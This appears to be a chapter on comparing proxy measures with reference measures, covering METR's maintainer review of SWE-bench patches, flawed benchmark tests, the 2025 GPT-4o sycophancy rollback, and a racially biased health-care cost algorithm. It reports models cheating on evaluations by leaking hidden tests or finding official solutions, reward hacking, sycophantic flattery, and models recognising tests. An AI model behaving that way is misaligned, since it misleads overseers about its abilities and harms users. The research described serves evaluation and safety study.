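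To measure how much training changed a model, people need to grade samples of its outputs from both before and after training. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a feature that makes a chatbot write more plainly. An LLM judge that favours long answers finds no measurable effect. The student then grades 15 random outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them, and uses the grades to estimate the judge's bias for each version. After correcting for this bias, the comparison shows that the feature helps.

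The corrected estimate still contains the graders' own errors, which can also grow during optimisation, as they did for Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators. If the 200 grades record only whether answers meet the rubric, the correction will fix the panel's mistakes in applying the rubric but won't account for any qualities the rubric omits. To include those qualities, people would have to judge whole answers by what they want from them.

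## Coding agents' patches reviewed by project maintainers

A software project's *maintainers* decide which proposed changes to merge into its code, judging each change as a whole by what they want from it. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed code changes by AI agents. Most of the changes had already passed a standard set of automated tests. The tests are the proxy, and the maintainers' decisions are the reference measure.

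### The benchmark and its tests

The tests belong to SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023. Each problem starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a developer has already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the patch must then pass every test in two sets that the agent does not see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set, called regression tests, already pass on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which shows that it has not broken anything else they cover.

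In 2024, OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of these problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, with three engineers per problem. It published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best models were solving about 81% of them.

### The reviews

METR took patches for 95 of the 500 issues, written by four versions of Anthropic's Claude and by OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects from before each issue was fixed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, although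 the style of some may have revealed the author.

The maintainers did not have the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change, so METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

METR counted an attempt as a success only if the patch passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it, so patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. This assumes that maintainers would not have merged any patch that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests. These 31 seem to be part of the 296, because METR's counts of passing patches add up to 265. The result supports the assumption, but the sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. At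 that rate, the gap between the tests and the maintainers would be about 8 points smaller than METR's unadjusted figure.

### Human patches that maintainers rejected

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. All of them pass the tests, but the maintainers accepted only 68%.

The maintainers thought the human patches they rejected were close to mergeable. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they put about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR concludes that whether a nearly mergeable patch gets accepted depends partly on the reviewer's taste. That is plausible, but a project's standards may also have risen since it merged the patch, in which case the rejection is correct by today's standard and there is no noise to remove. The study can't separate taste from standards because it did not have two maintainers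 review the same patch, and even the scikit-learn patches were split at random between that project's two maintainers.

The 68% might also be too high, because the human patches are in the projects' history and METR acknowledges that a maintainer could have recognised one. If so, maintainers would accept fewer than 68% of human patches they had not seen before.

### Three severities from the same reviews

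| What counts as success with maintainers | Average on the tests | Average with maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Accepted, divided by the human baseline of 68% | 58% | 34% | 24.2 points |
| Rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable | 58% | 34% | 23.8 points |

METR reported the gaps, with standard errors of 2.0 to 2.7 points, and the averages can be calculated from them. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. This narrowed the gap from 34.9 to 24.2 points, so the acceptance rate rose by 10.7 points. It must therefore have been about 23% before the division, and the pass rate on the tests about 58%.

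The raw gap of 34.9 points counts every rejection as correct. It is useful for estimating how many test-passing patches a maintainer would send back. It does not measure how much worse agents are than people, because human patches also have a raw gap of 32 points. All of them passed the tests, but maintainers accepted only 68%. It is fairer to compare only patches that passed the tests, of which maintainers accepted about 40% from agents and 68% from people.

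**The normalised gap** of 24.2 points treats maintainers' rejections of human patches as noise. Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers would also reject 32% of agents' patches that were just as good as the human ones, and that they never accept a patch they should have rejected. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for imperfect evaluators, with a true positive rate of 68% and a false positive rate of zero.

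The assumption that maintainers never accept an unacceptable patch is doubtful. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. A later fix does not prove that merging was a mistake, but it suggests that maintainers miss some faults when they accept patches. If METR's maintainers wrongly accepted 10% of the unacceptable patches that passed the tests, the share of passing patches that were truly acceptable would be (40 − 10) / (68 − 10), or about 51%, instead of 58%. The normalised gap would then be about 28 points.

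The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, a result of 68% is compatible with a true rate from 54% to 80%, and METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty. The calculated gap is about 15 points if the true rate is 54% and about 29 points if it is 80%, before allowing for any error in the agents' own scores.

The progress-based gap of 23.8 points uses a lower standard for success instead of correcting for noise. It assumes that a patch 80% of the way to acceptance is good enough, perhaps because someone can finish it with little work, and that maintainers can estimate such percentages. It matches the normalised gap almost exactly, but only by coincidence, because the normalised gap rescales the acceptances while the progress-based gap counts additional patches as successes. METR also divided the progress scores by their own human baseline and describes the result as very similar to its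 main one. However, dividing the 34% of agent patches that meet the 80% threshold by the 85% of human patches that do gives 40%, which leaves a gap of about 18 points.

By all three measures, the tests overstate how much of the agents' work maintainers would accept. The normalised gap is the best of the three for comparing agents with people, as long as the weak baseline is reported with it. It varies widely between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the study can't separate the project's standards from that reviewer's.

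### A weak result about the trend

Test scores rose faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year after normalisation, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. Without normalisation, the difference was 15.5 points a year. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The gap widened over time in Sphinx and pytest but not in scikit-learn. METR treats these results as only suggestive.

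The blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several curves to METR's acceptance rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a gentle rise, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support this conclusion, and the maintainers' reasons for rejection suggest that models did improve. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. This progress hardly changed the acceptance rate, which counts both kinds of failure as rejections.

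### A gap between two standards

The study compares two standards for the same patches, but it does not show that training on tests caused the difference. The agents did not see these tests while they worked, and METR had no version of each model from before optimisation, so the gap may already have existed then. Many rejections concerned code quality, which the tests do not check, so even a person who had never heard of the benchmark could write a patch that passes the tests but that a maintainer would reject.

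The study does not show that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR expects that better prompting would remove many complaints about quality and conventions. It concludes only that a score of 60% on the benchmark does not mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues.

### Tests that reject correct work

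So far the maintainers have been stricter than the tests. But tests can also be too strict, and an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found many that were. The audit covered the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issues they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

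In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't requested. One such problem came from a fix for three separate issues, but its description covers only one of them.

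OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model had struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty problems in this group alone make up 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). Epoch AI, a research institute, had been confident that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

A model may also pass an unfair test through memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

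OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of these problems broken, and that human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The model that scored 80.3% failed only 19.7% of the problems, so by either estimate it passed some broken ones. Some broken problems have tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers named this fault most often for 9.4% of the problems, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

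Neither audit measured how many correct patches the strict tests had rejected. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated this for SWE-bench Verified in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. Two AI judges read each problem and its tests, and flagged the problem if the tests would fail some reasonable, correct fix. The judges flagged 23% of the problems. On a separate set that people had already classified, they caught 89% of the problems with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. An AI model then loosened the flagged tests. The researchers regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new fix, and 61% passed.

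Some of those patches are surely wrong, because looser tests also let incorrect patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed, so they present their result as an upper limit. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 solved problems to each of the 30 best submissions, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points.

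This result and METR's one case in 27 can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Aggarwal and Hu asked whether a patch fixes the reported problem, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge it, and they declined most of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Suppose that strict tests wrongly failed 9% of the attempts in METR's study, and that maintainers would have accepted 40% of those, the same share as for passing patches. The raw gap would narrow by less than 4 points. Strict tests therefore affect the benchmark score much more than they affect the gap between that score and the maintainers' acceptance rate.

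### Visible and hidden tests

Like the work by Zhao and colleagues, *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared visible tests with hidden ones. It used 449 problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a patch, and a separate system using the same model wrote a test. The benchmark's own tests were the hidden ones.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. For GPT-4o the share was 33.0%. These are baseline rates, measured before any patches were revised to pass the generated tests. The researchers then let the model revise its failures for up to 15 rounds. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden ones. Of the other eight, one had already been correct before revision. Two patches outside those eight were correct before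 revision but not after. The number of problems passing the generated tests therefore rose by 22 and the number actually solved rose by five, a transferred share of 23%.

The overall failure rate rose from 21.8% to 25.5%. This understates the damage, because most of the 251 passing patches had passed before any revision and so dilute the poor results of the revised ones.

Ahmed and colleagues did not determine whether each mismatch came from a bad patch or a bad generated test. OpenAI later found the study's hidden tests to be too strict in many cases, so some of the 14 failures may be correct patches.

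Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out tests grows with program size. In the abstract, they report an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. In the text, they give 27 points and apply the figure to the 90th percentile, so it describes the worst runs, not typical ones. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Showing agents more of the harder tests cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

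A hidden test is a good reference only if the agent cannot see it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that the public copies of SWE-bench Pro contained each project's later history, including the correct fix, which an agent could find with ordinary commands. Removing that history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that found both the official solution and the hidden tests on its machine, submitted the solution, and ran the tests to confirm it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, grades every patch again in a clean environment and excludes problems with defective tests.

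Hidden tests can also be incomplete, or fail honest attempts that contain mistakes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with human review on 145 programming problems. Six of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classed one of the six as a hack, three as shortcuts that could not solve the problem in general, and two as legitimate attempts. Three other shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones. The numbers are small, but a count of hidden-test failures would have included the two legitimate attempts and missed these three shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore does not treat failure on hidden tests as sufficient evidence of reward hacking.

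### Time horizons when a model cheats

METR often expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Small differences in scoring can produce large differences in time horizon. In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its patches and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers it a robust finding that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

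In June 2026, results on the same scale were much more spread out for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) tested it on its own suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

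| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is accurate if the model cheated because it could not do the task, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly and cheated because that was easier. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

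The two higher figures are also far outside the range the tasks can measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, but 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having noticed all the cheating, because any successful cheat it missed was counted as a success.

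## The GPT-4o update that user ratings approved

No automated test can settle whether a chatbot gave good advice about a quarrel with a friend or a business idea, so developers often rely on whether people liked the reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in a trial had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

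### A reward from user ratings

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it rewards the model for a weighted mix of qualities, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

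A new reward can do this without anyone changing the old one. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI has not published the real weights. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that this model was too easy to overoptimise. That is an outsider's inference, though it fits what OpenAI has disclosed.

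### The checks before release

OpenAI's last check before a release is usually an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail in a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

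| Check | What it covered | Result | Favoured release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates | Yes |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | Yes |
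| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly "off" | No |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release checks did not include one | None | No evidence |
| Harm to users | Nothing, because OpenAI did not record it as an outcome | None | No evidence |

The two accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific concern about sycophancy to weigh against its metrics.

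OpenAI decided to launch because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### Why there is no severity figure

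User ratings were part of both the reward and the evaluation. If training had produced replies that a reward model scored highly but real users disliked, the A/B test could still have caught them, because users in the trial would have rated them badly. It could not catch replies that users liked but that were bad for them, because approval counted as success in both the reward and the test. Preferences and return visits were measured separately from the thumbs ratings, but flattery is likely to raise all three.

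To measure the severity of the failure, OpenAI would have needed to compare the old and new models against a reference that did not depend on user approval. A test for sycophancy could have provided one, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI has not published the size of the gain in user ratings or a count of flattering replies before and after the update, so outsiders cannot calculate even a rough measured gap.

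Another problem is that comparing the April update with the version OpenAI restored would have measured only the flattery that the update added. OpenAI described the restored version, from late March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version.

A count of flattering replies would not have measured harm either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span several versions of the model and have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many the April update caused. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. After it released GPT-5 in August, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs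 of psychosis or mania. This is a prevalence, so it includes some people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

Lambert raises the possibility that the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all conversations could hide the harm to people who asked for personal advice.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers more weight, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

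OpenAI continued to treat return visits as a measure of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people accomplished what they came for. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it said this showed that ChatGPT was useful. People may return for that reason, but they also return to things that flatter them. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

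### What flattering replies do to people

Later experiments measured some of the effects that OpenAI had not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to affirm or to disapprove of their actions.

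| Effect of the flattering reply, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

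A developer who saw only the last two rows would choose the flattering chatbot. If quality ratings are the proxy and willingness to repair the relationship is the reference, the transferred share is negative in all three experiments. Only the sign of this share is meaningful, because a point on one rating is not equivalent to a point on the other.

Whether being less willing to apologise is bad for the user depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the readers' verdict at least gives a reason to think an apology was due. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. They reflect what participants intended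 after one session, not what they did later.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with two of these problems. They randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the flattering version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them, but were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

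The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility, so the harm they detected was narrow. They had chosen topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and ordinary use would probably show less harm. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

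Ratings from real use fit this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the model confirmed that someone was being persecuted. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This does not show that the same users would have rated a more careful answer lower, and the researchers measured the risk of harm, not actual harm.

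Some users would deny that their approval is a mistake. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt by users who found its successor cold. OpenAI put GPT-4o's remaining daily users at 0.1% of the total, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate. Anyone measuring users' interests has to decide whether GPT-4o was good or bad for these people.

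### Requirements for a deployment estimate

To measure how much an update harms or helps people, a company needs a randomly assigned comparison group. A/B tests already provide one, so OpenAI would only have needed to follow people for longer and record different outcomes.

A/B tests commonly measure engagement over one week. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Meta that use this window, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports the same window for chatbots designed to be engaging. A week is too short to observe a friendship fading or a bad business decision failing. Ibrahim and colleagues' study lasted three weeks, which was still too short to show whether the effects grow or level off over months.

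The outcome also has to lie outside the reward. Li and colleagues built a tool that predicts A/B results before any user sees the new model, starting from the probability that a user returns within six hours. In 113 later comparisons, it never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. The tool saves a company time, but it predicts engagement, and a user may return because the last answer was useful, wrong or flattering.

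OpenAI now has AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates, and keeps this signal out of training. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. The method should find replies that upset people, but it is less suited to finding flattery, which may improve a person's mood at the time. A survey weeks later, or a record of whether people acted on the advice and regretted it, would be a better reference for flattery.

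Measures of satisfaction should include users who left, because average ratings can rise when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose each version of a chatbot starts with 1,000 users. With the old version, 900 stay and rate it 7.0 out of 10 on average. With the new version, 800 stay and rate it 7.2. If everyone who left would have given a 3, the averages across all 1,000 users are 6.6 for the old version and 6.36 for the new one, so satisfaction fell although the visible ratings rose. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, describes users who noticed the flattery and stopped conversing with chatbots, using them only for practical tasks. These people would still count as active users.

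In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 15.7% of the participants who had a chatbot did not complete all the sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbot versions. The researchers kept the dropouts in the analysis by estimating their missing answers from the available data. This works only if the people who left resemble those who stayed and had given similar answers earlier, which is doubtful if some left because of the flattery.

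Detecting an increase in a rare harm requires a large trial. Suppose 0.07% of users would show signs of psychosis or mania anyway, and an update doubles this to 0.14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group. Both groups together would have been about 0.014% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time. Mistakes in identifying the signs would raise the number needed, but finding enough users would still be easier than deciding whether to expose that many people to a model the company suspects of causing psychosis. A good test for sycophancy beforehand would reduce the need to expose them.

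### Tests that models recognise

Tests before release have a different weakness, because a model may recognise them and behave better than it would with real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The model seems to have recognised most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

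A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act differently as a result. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning. They found mentions of being tested for good behaviour in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI states on its alignment research blog that this awareness has already influenced the results of such tests on current models.

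Researchers can look for what makes a model recognise a test by running real tasks in an artificial environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute took coding tasks that its staff had given to an AI agent and ran them in its test environment. Because the tasks are real, if a model recognises them as tests, the cause is probably the environment.

### Replaying real conversations

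Laboratories can avoid most of these cues by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. To forecast misbehaviour after release, AI graders counted replies with any of 20 kinds of it. The same graders later checked the forecasts against real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as of real ones.

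OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many of them barely changed.

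The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would otherwise have been a factor of about 2.5.

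These factors don't include the graders' mistakes, because the same graders produced both the forecast and the result. The graders rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which might not reveal a future model's intentions.

Replay covers only part of real use. The study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Replay also cannot reliably measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. People may also use a new model differently from the old one. Outside researchers have no access to private traffic, and estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent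 private data.

Replaying conversations and grading the new replies for flattery would probably have exposed the change in GPT-4o before its release. It could not have shown how the flattery affected people, because each replayed conversation stops after one new reply, which no user reads.

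## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Hospitals keep patients' diagnoses, test results and bills for years. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records to examine a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, and health systems used the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Cost was therefore a proxy for need, which no record contains.

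### The algorithm and the data

Care-management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and other help. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide who gets them. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Ideally the places would go to those who would benefit most, but estimating benefit means knowing how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and developers then use future cost as a proxy for need. The study tests only the substitution of cost for need.

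The algorithm takes a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, and predicts total medical spending in the following year. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctor to consider it.

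Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, which came to 88,080 and 11,929 patient-years (one patient's data for one year). All of them had insurance. The central comparison takes patients with the same score and checks whether the two groups were equally healthy in the year that the score was meant to predict:

average health of White patients with score R = average health of Black patients with score R

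If the score measures need equally well in both groups, this should hold at every R. The comparison subtracts one group's health from the other's, so health and the score don't need to be on the same scale.

### Differences at the same score

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Compared with White patients at the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure (by 5.7 mmHg systolic), higher blood sugar (by 0.6 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of the average over recent months), worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

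Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that the blood pressure difference implies 7.6% higher mortality and the blood sugar difference 30%. They did not count deaths, and inferring deaths from a laboratory value has gone badly wrong in drug trials. Cholesterol looks like the weakest of the five measures. Without matching on score, average cholesterol was nearly equal in the two groups, at 103.0 mg/dL for Black patients and 103.4 for White patients.

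The algorithm selected too few Black patients relative to how ill they were, but selection rates alone would not have revealed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so by that measure the algorithm seemed, if anything, to favour them.

To measure this, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

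### Why cost tracked need differently

The algorithm predicted cost well, so an audit of its cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The proxy failed because cost did not reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same particular illnesses. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

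Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of reason. Poorer patients face barriers to care even when they have insurance, such as transport, inflexible jobs and child care. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, doctors' misjudgements of pain, or patients' distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor rather than a White one.

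Simple arithmetic shows how a cost difference becomes a health difference:

extra conditions at the same cost = cost shortfall / cost of one more condition

If each condition added $2,000 to the annual bill (a made-up figure), a shortfall of $1,801 would leave Black patients with 0.9 more conditions than White patients with the same bill. This gap would remain even if the algorithm predicted cost perfectly.

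### Agreement among measures that err for different reasons

None of these health measures is the target. A count of conditions treats mild and severe diabetes alike. Blood sugar measures severity, but of one disease. For any such measure,

measured difference between groups = true difference in need + difference in the measure's error between groups

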